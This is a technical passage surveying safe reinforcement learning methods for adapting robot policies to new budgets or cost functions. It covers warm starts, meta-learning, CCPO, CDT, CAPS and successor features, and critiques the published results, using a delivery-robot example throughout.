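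Discussions of new constraints often treat three separate claims as one: that the old policy is unsafe (over a budget), that it is no longer the best, and that the designer must retrain from scratch. Whether the first two are true depends on the kind of change. The table assumes that the old policy was the best one under the old constraint.

| Change | Is the old policy unsafe? | If it is still safe, can another policy be better? |
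|---|---|---|
| Looser budget | No | Yes, if the old budget restricted it |
| Tighter budget | Yes, if its cost is above the new budget | No |
| Added constraint | Yes, if it breaks the added limit | No |
| New cost function | Possibly, unless the new cost is nowhere higher | Yes |

Only a new cost function leaves both questions unanswered, and the old critics and test results are also least useful after this change.

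The claim about retraining from scratch doesn't follow from any of the four premises. They imply that the old networks can give wrong answers under a new constraint, but not that these networks are a worse starting point than untrained ones. After a hazard zone moves, the walls are in the same places and the robot's motors respond as before, so much of what the networks have learned about both may still be useful.

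Girstl and colleagues introduce the problem with the strong form of the claim that a trained policy does not carry over to a new constraint. Later in the paper, they say only that existing methods need complete runs in the environment to adapt to new costs, which is much weaker and easier to defend. Their own agents adapted to new hazard layouts starting from networks trained on an old one.

Anwar and colleagues' algorithm also reuses a policy during the inference stage. The published version initialises the policy network once, before the first round, and keeps training it as the estimated cost changes, so the network faces a slightly different constraint each round. Because policy training is slow, the algorithm also updates the cost several times using runs from a single policy, and stops when the policy for the new cost would differ too much from the one that produced the runs. These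 changes to the constraint are small, and a network that adapts to many small changes may still fail to adapt to a large one.

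## Starting from the old policy instead of from scratch

The repeated updates in Anwar and colleagues' algorithm are a mild form of *warm start*, in which training under a new constraint starts from networks trained under an old one. A warm start can keep the robot's motor skills and its perception layers, which recognise things like walls and lawns in a camera image. If the designer also trained a model of the dynamics, it can be reused because its predictions of the next state don't depend on the constraint. The designer can also relabel stored steps with the new cost, as with an offline log.

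The old policy's perception layers may lack features that the new constraint requires. Training with a limit on grass alone does little to teach a network to tell pedestrians from lampposts, which it must do to satisfy a limit on steps near people.

### What can make a warm start go badly

The old multiplier may be wrong for the new constraint. Suppose the delivery robot was trained with a grass budget of 4, so its multiplier is about 2/3. If the budget drops to 1, the right multiplier is 1.5. With a step size of 0.01, the robot has to exceed the new budget by about 83 grass steps in total before the multiplier reaches 1.5. Starting the multiplier from zero would take 150, so the old multiplier helps here.

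If the budget rises from 1 to 4 instead, the old multiplier of 1.5 is too high. The robot takes route B for about 42 deliveries while the multiplier falls, and earns 6 per delivery rather than 7.33. But it stays within its budget, while starting with a multiplier of zero would let it exceed the budget by about 67 grass steps.

The mismatch can be much larger when the cost function changes, because the new cost may be in different units. With a budget of 4, a multiplier of 100 would keep the robot on route C for about 2,460 deliveries, since each delivery without grass lowers the multiplier by only 0.04. In that case it's better to reset the multiplier and keep the networks.

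A trained policy may also have stopped exploring. It might take route C only once in a thousand deliveries, whereas an untrained policy that picks routes at random takes it a third of the time. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020) warn in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* that a policy that starts with very little randomness may never explore, and that ordinary fine-tuning does not ensure that the policy meets its constraints in every episode.

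Their own method, SPACE, uses the old policy as a guide even if it breaks the new constraints. Each round has three steps:

1. The new policy changes to earn more reward.
2. It moves back to within a set distance of the old policy.
3. It moves to the nearest policy that it predicts will meet the cost budget.

The distance in step 2 starts small and grows whenever cost has risen or reward has fallen, so an unsafe old policy gradually loses influence. Across five control tasks, Yang and colleagues report an average of 40% more reward than competing methods and a tenth as many violations. This is good evidence that an old policy can be useful under constraints it violates, but weaker evidence about starting from the old policy's weights, because SPACE doesn't pre-train a policy and then fine-tune it.

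*SafeAdapt* (2026) keeps the policy within the old constraint during further training. It computes a region of network weights around the old policy in which every policy provably meets the old task's safety specification, and clips the weights back into this region after every update. This would suit a designer who wants to add a constraint and keep the first one. If the new constraint replaces the old one, the guarantee still covers only the old constraint, and the region may not contain any policy that meets the new one.

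### A warm start that did worse than a fresh one

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, compared starting from a trained policy with starting from scratch. They trained a policy and critics offline, then continued training with live feedback on a task where a simulated ball runs in circles under a cost limit of 20. The warm-started policy was reasonably good at first, but its cost then stayed far below the limit and it did worse than a policy trained from random networks.

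Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost critic. They trained offline with CPQ, which raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, and most steps in the log had no cost. The critic therefore estimated a low cost for the logged behaviour and a high cost for almost everything else, which discouraged exploration. Offline training also provided no suitable starting value for the multiplier.

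They fixed both problems. Before the agent acted again, they retrained the critics on the log to evaluate the old policy without CPQ's extra penalty. During further training, they adjusted the multiplier with a form of PID control. The warm-started policy reached a much higher reward within a few online steps and stayed within the limit.

Only the source of the data changed in this experiment, not the constraint. No published experiment seems to compare a warm start with a fresh one when only the constraint changes. Chen and colleagues' remedy suggests a sensible procedure for that case, which is to relabel stored steps with the new cost, refit the cost critic for the old policy, and only then update the policy.

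Without such a comparison, the choice depends on circumstances. A warm start makes more sense if the old policy nearly meets the new constraint, or if training happens on a real robot, where random actions are dangerous. Starting from scratch makes more sense if the best policy under the new constraint mostly visits states the old one avoided, and if the designer has a simulator as fast as CRAX, where violations do no harm.

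### New bodies and new tasks under the same limit

Safe continual reinforcement learning studies agents that face a series of tasks and start each one with the networks from the last. They have to stay within a cost limit and also remember earlier tasks. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, built three robotic benchmarks for this problem:

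| Benchmark | What changes | Constraint throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged HalfCheetah Velocity | A two-legged runner loses or regains a leg every million steps | Speed of at most 3.21 m/s |
| Damaged Ant Velocity | A four-legged robot loses or regains two legs every million steps | Speed of at most 2.62 m/s |
| Safe Continual World | An arm switches between closing a tap, pushing a button and closing a drawer every two million steps | Do not tip over a coffee mug |

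The dynamics change in the first two benchmarks, and the task and its reward change in the third, but the constraint stays the same in all three. The study therefore measures how well agents keep to an old limit in new circumstances, which is a different problem from adapting to a new limit.

Two methods in the next table are new, and both build on *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which makes it harder to change the network weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. "Forgetting" is the drop in reward when the agent returns to a task, as a fraction of the reward range.

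| Method | Forgetting, HalfCheetah | Cost, HalfCheetah | Forgetting, Ant | Cost, Ant | Success, arm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.24 | 7,368 | 0.02 | 9,181 | 89% |
| CPO | 0.59 | 496 | 0.30 | 886 | 85% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.28 | 831 | 0.00 | 1,010 | 12% |
| PPO with PID | 0.24 | 577 | 0.01 | 801 | 1% |
| PPO with EWC | 0.24 | 6,423 | 0.01 | 11,062 | 88% |
| Safe EWC | 0.18 | 393 | 0.05 | 312 | 14% |
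| CF-EWC | 0.22 | 6,294 | 0.01 | 11,209 | 79% |

Coursey and colleagues conclude that safe methods reduce cost but tend to forget more. The table clearly shows the reduction in cost, but the evidence for more forgetting comes mostly from CPO. PPO with PID forgot no more than ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah, and both multiplier methods forgot less than PPO on Ant. CPO also uses a different underlying algorithm from the others, and Coursey and colleagues suggest that this is why it learned Ant faster, which would have left it with more performance to lose.

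CPO also tipped the mug more often just after the arm switched from the tap to the button. This happened again the second time the arm made that switch, even though the rule about the mug had not changed. If a new task is enough to cause a burst of violations, a new constraint probably is too.

Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward and adds the EWC penalty. It had the lowest cost on both running benchmarks but completed only 14% of the arm tasks. Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, and they suspect that this made the cost penalty too weak. However, the results match those of PPO with EWC to the last digit, so the cost penalty probably had no effect. This would happen if they added the measured cost as a plain number, which has no gradient with respect to the network's weights.

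CF-EWC does not change the reward, but gives less protection to weights associated with costly actions. It divides each recorded step's contribution to a weight's importance by one plus the step's cost. In the running tasks, a step costs 0 or 1, so an unsafe step still counts half as much as a safe one. CF-EWC does not discourage new violations, and its costs were close to those of PPO with EWC.

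Safe EWC could even be a hindrance after the cost function changes, because it protects the weights that helped the robot avoid the old hazards. Some of those weights may need to change.

The Ant results support the idea that motor skills carry over. With most methods, training on the intact robot made learning the damaged versions more efficient. But none of the methods restarted from untrained networks, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Replaying old data worked less well. With PPO, it gave the lowest reward on HalfCheetah, about 505 against 1,488 or more for the other methods, and ran out of memory on the other two benchmarks.

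*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a related method that adjusts safety constraints to current and predicted conditions. The method also estimates how fast the agent can adapt, and makes it more cautious if safe adaptation may take too long. In a simulated highway-merging task, the method led to fewer violations than fixed constraints did. But the algorithm changes the constraints in response to traffic conditions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a designer imposes an unrelated constraint.

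### Constrained meta-learning

A designer who expects changes can prepare for them during the original training. *Constrained meta-learning* trains on many CMDPs, usually in a simulator, so that adapting to a new one takes less data. The CMDPs may differ in their dynamics, rewards or cost functions.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, give an algorithm that also stays safe while it adapts. In the simulator, it samples CMDPs and selects a smaller set that has a close match for nearly every CMDP it is likely to meet. It finds a nearly optimal policy for each CMDP in the set, and one cautious policy that is feasible in all of them with some margin to spare. When a new CMDP arrives, it proceeds as follows:

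1. It picks the policy with the highest predicted reward as the candidate.
2. Before each run, it chooses the candidate with probability $\alpha$ and the cautious policy otherwise. At first $\alpha$ is zero.
3. It compares the average reward and cost so far with the predictions for this mixture. If the difference is too large to be chance or training error, it discards the candidate and returns to step 1.
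4. If the predictions hold up over enough runs, it raises $\alpha$.

Suppose the delivery robot has a grass budget of 1, its cautious policy is route C, and no route uses more than 8 grass steps. It can then try any candidate on one delivery in eight without going over budget on average.

The actual formula is more conservative. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a safety margin of 1, the first increase raises $\alpha$ to about 5%. If training errors are negligible, each later increase multiplies the odds of choosing the candidate by 1.5, so $\alpha$ passes one half after eight more increases.

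Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs is feasible and the final mixture is close to optimal. The proof requires a policy that is feasible with margin $\xi$ in every possible CMDP, and the new CMDP must come from the same distribution as the training ones. The first condition is easy to meet if the robot can stand still with zero safety cost.

The training set also has to match the new CMDP very closely. Their theorem allows a difference of at most

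$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\xi}{8L+18},\qquad L=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in the reward, cost and transition probabilities of any state and action. At $\gamma=0.9$ this is $\xi/1538$. Moving a hazard by one cell changes the cost of that cell by 1, so every hazard layout needs its own entry in the training set. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that advance training brings little benefit when the possible CMDPs are too varied.

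A method that needs less data can still need a lot. Step 4 waits until the statistical uncertainty is below a quarter of the safety margin. With a margin of 1, $\gamma=0.9$, 100,000 planned runs and the paper's error setting $\delta$ at 0.001, the first increase comes after about 63,000 runs.

They tested the algorithm on a 7 × 7 grid where a robot has to reach a goal and limit its time in unsafe cells. All the methods compared stayed safe, and theirs lost about half as much reward while learning as the next best. However, the test CMDPs differed only in how often the robot moved in a random direction, so, as in Coursey and colleagues' running benchmarks, the dynamics changed but not the constraint.

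### SCARED: adapting without changing the weights

In-context reinforcement learning keeps the network's weights fixed after training and adapts through the network's input, which includes a record of what the agent has done so far. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adds costs to this approach in a method called SCARED. The network receives up to 1,500 earlier steps, with their rewards and costs, and the budget left in the current episode. If a robot hit a hidden obstacle two episodes ago, the collision is in the record, so the robot can steer around that spot.

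The network learns to use the record by training on many randomly generated CMDPs and budgets. SCARED's training objective charges only for cost above the budget:

$$\sum_k J_k(\pi)-\lambda\sum_k\max\big(0,\ C_k(\pi)-d\big)$$

where $J_k$ and $C_k$ are the expected reward and cost of episode $k$. This avoids the tie that made a fixed penalty unreliable for the delivery robot. With a grass budget of 4 and $\lambda=1$, always taking A scores $10-4=6$, always taking B also scores 6, and the best mixture scores 7.33. Moeini and colleagues prove that a solution at which their updates come to rest is feasible and optimal, provided there is no duality gap, but not that training reaches one. Their code also differs from the formula, because it penalises individual episodes that go over budget instead of the expected excess.

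They tested SCARED on three kinds of task:

- In SafeDarkRoom, an agent on a 9 × 9 grid looks for a hidden goal among hidden obstacles, 25 in one example. It perceives only its own position.
- SafeDarkMujoco is a continuous version with a simulated Point or Car robot, which also has no sensors for the goal or obstacles.
- In SafeVelocity, HalfCheetah and Ant have target speeds that did not occur in training.

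In the first two, goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edges in the tests. The agent cannot see the obstacles, so each layout is a new cost function. The tests are therefore more relevant to a changed constraint than those of Coursey and colleagues or Ni and Kamgarpour, although moving the goal also changes the reward.

SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell in every environment as the record grew. It did better than a network trained to imitate the learning histories of PPO-Lagrangian and two meta-learning methods that updated their weights during the test. It earned more reward when given a larger budget, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. In the two hidden-obstacle tasks, the test budgets were within the range used in training, so these results don't show how it would handle a much tighter budget.

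The comparison with meta-learning may overstate SCARED's advantage. Moeini and colleagues report that the meta-learning networks had about 200,000 parameters, while SCARED's network on SafeDarkRoom had about 6 million. SafeMeta, one of the meta-learning methods, failed to reduce violations in this comparison but stayed safe on Ni and Kamgarpour's grid, where it started from a policy that was feasible in every test and the hazards never moved.

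SCARED needs a cost signal while it operates, and it depends on a long record. In SafeDarkRoom, it performed poorly when Moeini and colleagues cut the record from 1,500 steps, enough for 50 full-length episodes, to 150, enough for five.

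## One policy for many budgets

SCARED receives the remaining budget and a long record of past steps, because both the hazards and the budget may be new. If the cost function stays fixed and only the budget changes, the policy doesn't need that record. It can take the budget as an extra input, so the designer can change the budget without further training.

Adapting a policy to a new budget is much easier than adapting it to a new cost function, because every cost label in the old data is still correct and only one number changes.

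### Budgets inside and outside the trained range

Suppose a designer has trained the delivery robot for grass budgets of 3, 5 and 7. The best policies take route A on 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 of deliveries, respectively, and route B on the rest.

For a budget of 4, the robot can toss a coin before each delivery to choose between the policies for 3 and 5. It then takes A one third of the time, which is exactly the right share for this budget. In other tasks, too, a mixture of two trained policies can meet any budget between theirs, although it may earn less than the best policy for that budget.

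A budget above 7 is also safe, because the policy for 7 still meets it.

Budgets below 3 are the difficult case. The share of A falls by 1/6 each time the budget drops by one, so at a budget of 1 the same pattern would give an impossible share of −1/6. The nearest possible policy always takes B, which uses 2 grass steps, twice the budget. The right policy mixes B with route C, which none of the three trained policies uses.

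### Budgeted MDPs

A budgeted MDP makes the remaining budget part of the state. The policy chooses both an action and how much of the budget to leave for each situation that may follow. With an average budget of 4 grass steps, the delivery robot could have a budget of 8 on a third of its deliveries and 2 on the rest. It would then take A on the first group and B on the second, which is the best policy.

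A simpler version subtracts each cost from the budget as the agent incurs it. This turns a limit on the average into a limit on every run. With a budget of 4 grass steps per delivery, A would always exceed the budget, so the robot would always take B, as it did under CPQ. Sauté, one of the methods in the CRAX comparison, subtracts costs this way.

In either version, the agent has to learn what each state is worth at every budget it may have left. Most of the later work tries to do this with data from only a few budgets.

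### CCPO: estimating values at budgets nobody tried

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces CCPO, a method with two modules that trains agents at a few budgets and generalizes to the others.

The first, versatile value estimation, splits each critic into two lists of numbers:

$$Q(s,a\,|\,d)=\psi(s,a)^\top z(d)$$

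The list $\psi$ depends on the state and action, and $z$ depends only on the budget $d$. Reward and cost each have their own pair of lists. If the agents collected data at budgets of 20 and 40, the critic can estimate values at 30 by calculating $z(30)$ and combining it with the same $\psi$.

The second module, conditioned variational inference, trains the policy. For each of many budgets, including ones no agent has used, it calculates ideal action probabilities:

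$$\pi^*(a|s,d)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a|s,d)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a|d)-\lambda_d\,Q_C(s,a|d)}{\eta_d}\Big)$$

This resembles the ideal update in FOCOPS, but every budget has its own multiplier $\lambda_d$ and temperature $\eta_d$. CCPO finds both by solving a small convex problem, then trains one network to match the ideal probabilities at all the sampled budgets. It has to use the critics' estimates to find the multiplier because it has no measured costs for budgets at which no agent has acted.

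Yao and colleagues trained at budgets of 20, 40 and 60 and tested at 13 budgets from 10 to 70. The table shows how much the cost exceeded the budget, averaged over all 13. One baseline is SAC-Lagrangian with the budget added to the state. The other two train separate policies with PPO-Lagrangian or TRPO-Lagrangian, then combine the outputs of the two policies whose budgets are nearest the test budget. SAC and TRPO are standard training algorithms, like PPO.

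| Task | CCPO | SAC, budget in state | PPO policies combined | TRPO policies combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 | 5.32 | 3.11 | 4.50 |
| Car-Circle | 1.60 | 12.18 | 9.09 | 7.84 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 | 13.24 | 0.45 | 6.55 |
| Drone-Run | 0.23 | 8.66 | 9.46 | 47.97 |
| Ant-Run | 3.13 | 8.47 | 5.16 | 0.22 |

CCPO had the smallest violations on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, Ant-Run, the combined TRPO policies did much better on cost and earned only slightly less reward, 630 against 661. Yao and colleagues also report that CCPO with three training budgets beat combined TRPO policies with six, but that comparison leaves out Ant-Run.

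Combining the outputs of two policies differs from tossing a coin to choose one for each episode. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their outputs steers straight into it. The main results do not include a coin toss, and Yao and colleagues' definition of a violation would penalize one. They measure the excess cost in each episode, so a coin toss between policies with costs of 20 and 40 has an average violation of 5 at a budget of 30, although its average cost is 30.

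Only two of the 13 test budgets, 10 and 15, are tighter than any used in training, so the averages can be low even if the policy fails seriously at those two. On Ant-Run, an average of 3.13 could come from small violations at every budget, or from exceeding those two budgets by about 20 each and meeting all the others.

Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the violation at budgets within the target range, provided the training budgets divide that range evenly. The bound shrinks with more training budgets. It assumes that the critics split into $\psi$ and $z$, and that $z$ is close to a polynomial in the budget. The delivery robot's best reward has a corner at a budget of 2, where route C drops out, and a low-degree polynomial fits a corner badly.

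Both modules improve the results. Removing the special critics raised the average violation on Drone-Circle from 0.32 to 8.67, and removing the second module lowered the reward on Ant-Run from 661 to 466.

### CDT: asking for a reward and a cost

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) use a fixed log and no multiplier in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They say other offline methods need retraining because the multiplier can become unstable if the budget changes during training, so the designer has to fix the budget beforehand.

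Their method, CDT, treats control as a prediction problem. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, takes as input the recent states and actions, along with the reward and cost still to come in the run at each step. It learns to predict the next action in the log. To use the trained network, the designer sets target totals for the run, such as a reward of 80 and a cost of 10. After each step, the algorithm subtracts the reward and cost just received and uses the remainders as the new targets.

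The designer may ask for an impossible combination, such as a reward of 10 with a grass cost of 2, which no run in the delivery robot's log achieves. CDT handles such requests by adding relabelled copies of real runs to the log. Here it copies B, the best run with a cost of at most 2, and labels the copy with a reward of 10 and a cost of 2. The network then learns to give up reward rather than exceed the requested cost. With a budget of 4, CDT would still copy B, so this step also favours the best single run over a better mixture.

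Liu and colleagues tested CDT on five tasks with a budget of 10, using three random seeds and 20 episodes per seed. Reward is on a scale where 100 is the best run in the log, and cost is relative to the budget.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| CDT without relabelled copies | 85.0 | 1.54 | 0 of 5 |
| Transformer with a cost input only | 86.4 | 4.42 | 0 of 5 |
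| BC-Safe | 71.0 | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |

Simply adding the cost to a transformer's input was clearly not enough. BC-Safe was as reliable as CDT but earned less.

Liu and colleagues then kept the requested reward fixed and varied the requested cost. CDT's actual cost rose with the request but stayed below it. When they requested more cost than any logged run contained, CDT's actual cost levelled off, while a simpler network trained to imitate runs given their total cost either incurred much higher cost or lost reward. They describe this as extrapolation, but the limit is being loosened, so a policy can stay safe by doing what it already does.

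### Why a requested cost is not a guaranteed cost

With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, the basic form of CDT, without the relabelled copies, would learn these action probabilities:

$$\pi(a|s)=\pi_b(a|s)\,\frac{P(R,C\,|\,s,a)}{P(R,C\,|\,s)}$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the logging policy, and $P(R,C\,|\,s,a)$ is the probability that a logged run ends with the requested reward $R$ and cost $C$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula. It makes an action more likely if runs that included it often ended with the requested totals, but it does not account for the other ways those runs could have ended.

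Suppose a robot can take a shortcut through a courtyard for a reward of 10, or a detour for a reward of 3 and a cost of zero. The shortcut has a cost of zero when the courtyard is empty, which happens one time in ten, and a cost of 20 otherwise. In the log, the robot took each route equally often. If the designer now asks for a reward of 10 and a cost of zero, the only matching runs are those in which the robot took the shortcut and the courtyard was empty. The formula therefore gives the shortcut a probability of 1, and the new policy has an average cost of 18.

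Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem of lucky runs and remove rare outliers from CDT's training data. Such a filter might not help here, because one run in twenty ends this way.

Bai and colleagues also bound the gap between the request and the expected result. The gap is at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\Big)H^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest probability that a step turns out differently from usual, $\alpha$ is the smallest share of logged runs that match the request from any starting state, and $H$ is the number of steps. The request is therefore reliable only if matching runs are common and the environment is almost deterministic. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $H=100$, the expression is 220, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem does not specify.

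The cost inequality, as printed, also gives the less useful bound. It limits how far the expected cost can fall below the requested cost, but a designer concerned with safety needs to know how far the expected cost can rise above it.

### CAPS: switching policies at each step

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAPS, a method that doesn't use the budget in training. CAPS uses logged data to train one policy that maximises reward, one that minimises cost, and a critic for each. It can add policies that maximise reward minus a fixed multiple of cost, but the main version uses only the first two.

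At every step, each policy proposes an action. CAPS keeps the actions that satisfy

$$\text{cost so far}+Q_C(s,a)\le d$$

and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated cost. The cost critic $Q_C$ assumes that the robot will minimise cost from the next step onward, so the test asks whether the robot could still finish within the budget if it became as cautious as possible. The budget appears only in this test, and the designer can change it at any time, even in the middle of a run.

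The reward critic is based on the opposite assumption, that the robot will keep maximising reward. This can waste effort. With a budget of 5, a robot might enter a 12-step hazard corridor because it is a quick way to the goal, turn back when the budget no longer allows it to continue, and then take the long route.

Chemingui and colleagues prove that the expected total cost is at most $d+T\epsilon$ if the budget $d$ can be met. $T$ is the number of steps, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in lowest achievable cost between states that can follow the same action. In a deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is zero, so the bound equals the budget. Over 1,000 steps, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 allows the expected cost to exceed the budget by up to 100. The proof also assumes a perfect cost critic, which can't be learned from real logged data.

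Chemingui and colleagues tested CAPS on all 38 DSRL tasks, using two existing offline methods, IQL and SAC+BC, as the underlying training algorithm. Averaged over three budgets, CAPS stayed within budget on 34 tasks with IQL and 30 with SAC+BC, compared with 19 for CDT. They also counted the safe tasks at individual budgets. The first number in each row is the budget for Safety-Gymnasium, and the second is the budget for the other tasks.

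| Budget | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 40 | 33 | 35 | 25 |
| 60 / 30 | 33 | 34 | 22 |
| 40 / 20 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 30 / 15 | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| 20 / 10 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 10 / 5 | 18 | 15 | 11 |

All three become less reliable as the budget tightens, and at the tightest budget even the best is safe on fewer than half the tasks. Chemingui and colleagues point out that the benchmark was designed for looser budgets. But in Hu and colleagues' comparison, BC-Safe met a budget of 10 on nearly all of the same tasks. Although the two papers' results are not directly comparable, they suggest that training for one tight budget can still be safer than adjusting a general policy.

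CAPS also trades reward for safety. With IQL, its average reward on Safety-Gymnasium was 0.36, compared with 0.54 for CDT. On the four button-pressing tasks, CAPS with IQL stayed within budget, but its reward was between −0.08 and 0.14.

### Results in 2026

Bai and colleagues' RCDT takes the same requests as CDT but trains the policy differently. It gives more weight to logged runs with high reward and low cost, and it adds a reward critic and a cost critic. A multiplier on estimated cost rises when that cost is above a reference level. Because the reference level is chosen for each dataset, training again depends partly on a fixed budget, although the designer can still request other costs afterwards.

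RCDT exceeded the limit on 5 of 34 DSRL tasks and CDT on 11, with scores averaged over three budgets. RCDT's gain in reward came mostly from the driving tasks, where the average rose from 0.40 to 0.69. In Safety-Gymnasium it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59. The comparison omits the four button-pressing tasks, on which CDT's safety cost was around three times the budget in Chemingui and colleagues' tests. Averaging over budgets can also hide a violation at the tightest budget, as in the original DSRL evaluation.

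In *GAS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) address impossible requests more directly. They note that CDT cannot check whether a requested reward and cost are achievable together. Their method learns *goal functions*, which estimate the highest reward still achievable from the current state within the remaining cost budget. The policy then aims for that estimate instead of the reward the designer requested. To keep lucky outcomes from inflating the estimate, the goal functions predict a high but typical outcome, not the best one in the log.

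GAS also tries to combine good parts of different runs. If one logged robot drove carefully only in the first half of its run and another only in the second half, neither run has a low total cost, so a network trained only on totals may imitate neither. GAS also calculates rewards and costs over shorter segments, so it can find both careful halves. Across 12 scenarios, its developers report better safety than eight other methods at tight budgets and 6% higher performance at loose ones.

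Hu and colleagues' Q-learning Penalized Transformer (QPT) belongs to the same family, but their comparison uses a single budget, so it provides little evidence about how QPT performs when the budget changes.

### Several budgets at once

With more than one constraint, the designer needs a separate number for each budget. Five levels for each of three budgets give 125 combinations, and the constraints can interact, as the delivery robot's limits on grass and people did.

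*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in simulated robots with up to three constraints: staying within a boundary or avoiding collisions, not moving too fast, and not moving too slowly. For each constraint, a separate network, called an expert, predicts a realistic total reward given that constraint's remaining budget. Another network weights these predictions and combines them into one target reward. The action network then works much as in CDT, but uses Mamba, a type of network whose computation grows more slowly with input length than a transformer's.

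The combined target can be too optimistic because it is centred on a weighted average of the experts' predictions. In the delivery example, the best reward is 7.33 with the limit on grass, 10 with the limit on people, and 6.86 with both. Any weighted average of 7.33 and 10 is at least 7.33, so it overestimates the best reward under both limits. CORMA's experts learn only from runs with low cost, which may make their predictions more cautious in practice.

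In their main comparison, Ni and colleagues test ten tasks and report the worst cost relative to its budget, so a score above 1 means the robot broke at least one limit. A version of CDT with several cost inputs exceeded 1 on nine of the ten tasks, with an average of 1.37. CORMA stayed below 1 on all ten, with an average reward of 85 compared with 77 for CDT. When they removed the experts, CORMA met its limits on only four tasks, so the experts seem to matter more than the change of network.

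For their test of changed budgets, they measured how far a new combination lies from the nearest one in training:

$$\text{distance}=\min_{d'}\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(\frac{d_i-d'_i}{d'_i}\Big)^2}$$

where $d'$ ranges over the trained combinations and $N$ is the number of constraints. They divided the unseen combinations into slight, moderate and severe changes and tested a drone that had to fly in circles under all three constraints. CORMA kept every cost within its budget at all three levels, while the other methods' violations grew with the distance.

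This result is encouraging, but it comes from one task, and the distance treats looser and tighter budgets alike. If the delivery robot trained with budgets of 4 for grass and 2 for people, then budgets of 6 and 3 and budgets of 2 and 1 are both at a distance of 0.5. The old policy is safe under the looser budgets but may exceed both of the tighter ones.

### Why a budget input does not cover a new cost function

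A budget input sets how much of the old cost a policy may incur. If the delivery robot was trained with a cost that counts steps on grass, setting the budget to zero keeps it off the grass but does nothing to keep it away from people. CCPO's cost critic, the cost totals in CDT's log and the test in CAPS all use the old cost, whatever the budget.

A designer who anticipates a constraint can add it later without retraining. For example, a robot trained with separate budgets for grass and people can start work with a people budget so loose that it has no effect. Tightening that budget later puts the constraint into effect, but the designer must have a cost function for people before training begins.

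These methods differ in how much the designer could keep if an unforeseen cost function were introduced. CDT learns its actions and cost totals together, so the designer would have to relabel the log and retrain the whole network. In CAPS, the reward critic and the reward-maximising policy never use the cost, so the designer could keep both, relabel the log, and train only a new cost critic and a new cost-minimising policy. Chemingui and colleagues' main version of CAPS would need a small change first, because its two policies share most of their layers and retraining one would alter the other.

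## Separating the environment from the cost function

The cost critic in CAPS predicts totals of the cost it was trained on, so it is useless for an unforeseen cost function. A designer can avoid this by training a network to predict more basic quantities, such as how many steps the robot will spend on grass, near people or on gravel. These counts depend on the surroundings and the policy, but not on which steps the designer considers harmful.

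### Successor features

Let $\phi(s,a)$ be a list of numbers, the *features*, that describes each step. For the delivery robot it could have three entries, each 1 or 0, for grass, people and gravel. If the cost of a step is a weighted sum of its features, $c(s,a)=w_c\cdot\phi(s,a)$, then the expected cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q_C^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,w_c\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=w_c\cdot\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=w_c\cdot\psi^\pi(s,a)$$

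The weights can move outside the expectation because they are the same at every step. The list $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ contains the expected discounted total of each feature, called the policy's *successor features*. Expected reward can be written the same way, with its own weights $w_r$.

Suppose turning left at a junction leads to 3 steps on grass, 0 near people and 5 on gravel, while turning right leads to 0 on grass, 3 near people and 2 on gravel. Under a limit on grass, the weights are (1, 0, 0), and the costs are 3 for left and 0 for right. If the designer later limits gravel instead, the weights become (0, 0, 1), and the costs become 5 and 2. A single cost critic trained under the grass limit would have stored only the grass costs.

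A network learns successor features much as a critic learns cost, by moving $\psi(s,a)$ towards $\phi(s,a)+\gamma\psi(s',a')$. A small grid can have one feature for every state-action pair, which makes every possible cost function a weighted sum of features. Peter Dayan introduced an early version of this, the *successor representation*, in 1993. With one feature per pair, a grid with 100 cells and four moves needs 400 totals for each of 400 starting pairs, or 160,000 numbers.

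If the designer doesn't know the new weights, an algorithm can fit them by ordinary regression on a sample of steps labelled with the new cost.

New weights, like separate critics for grass and people, only let us evaluate an existing policy, not find the best policy for the new constraint.

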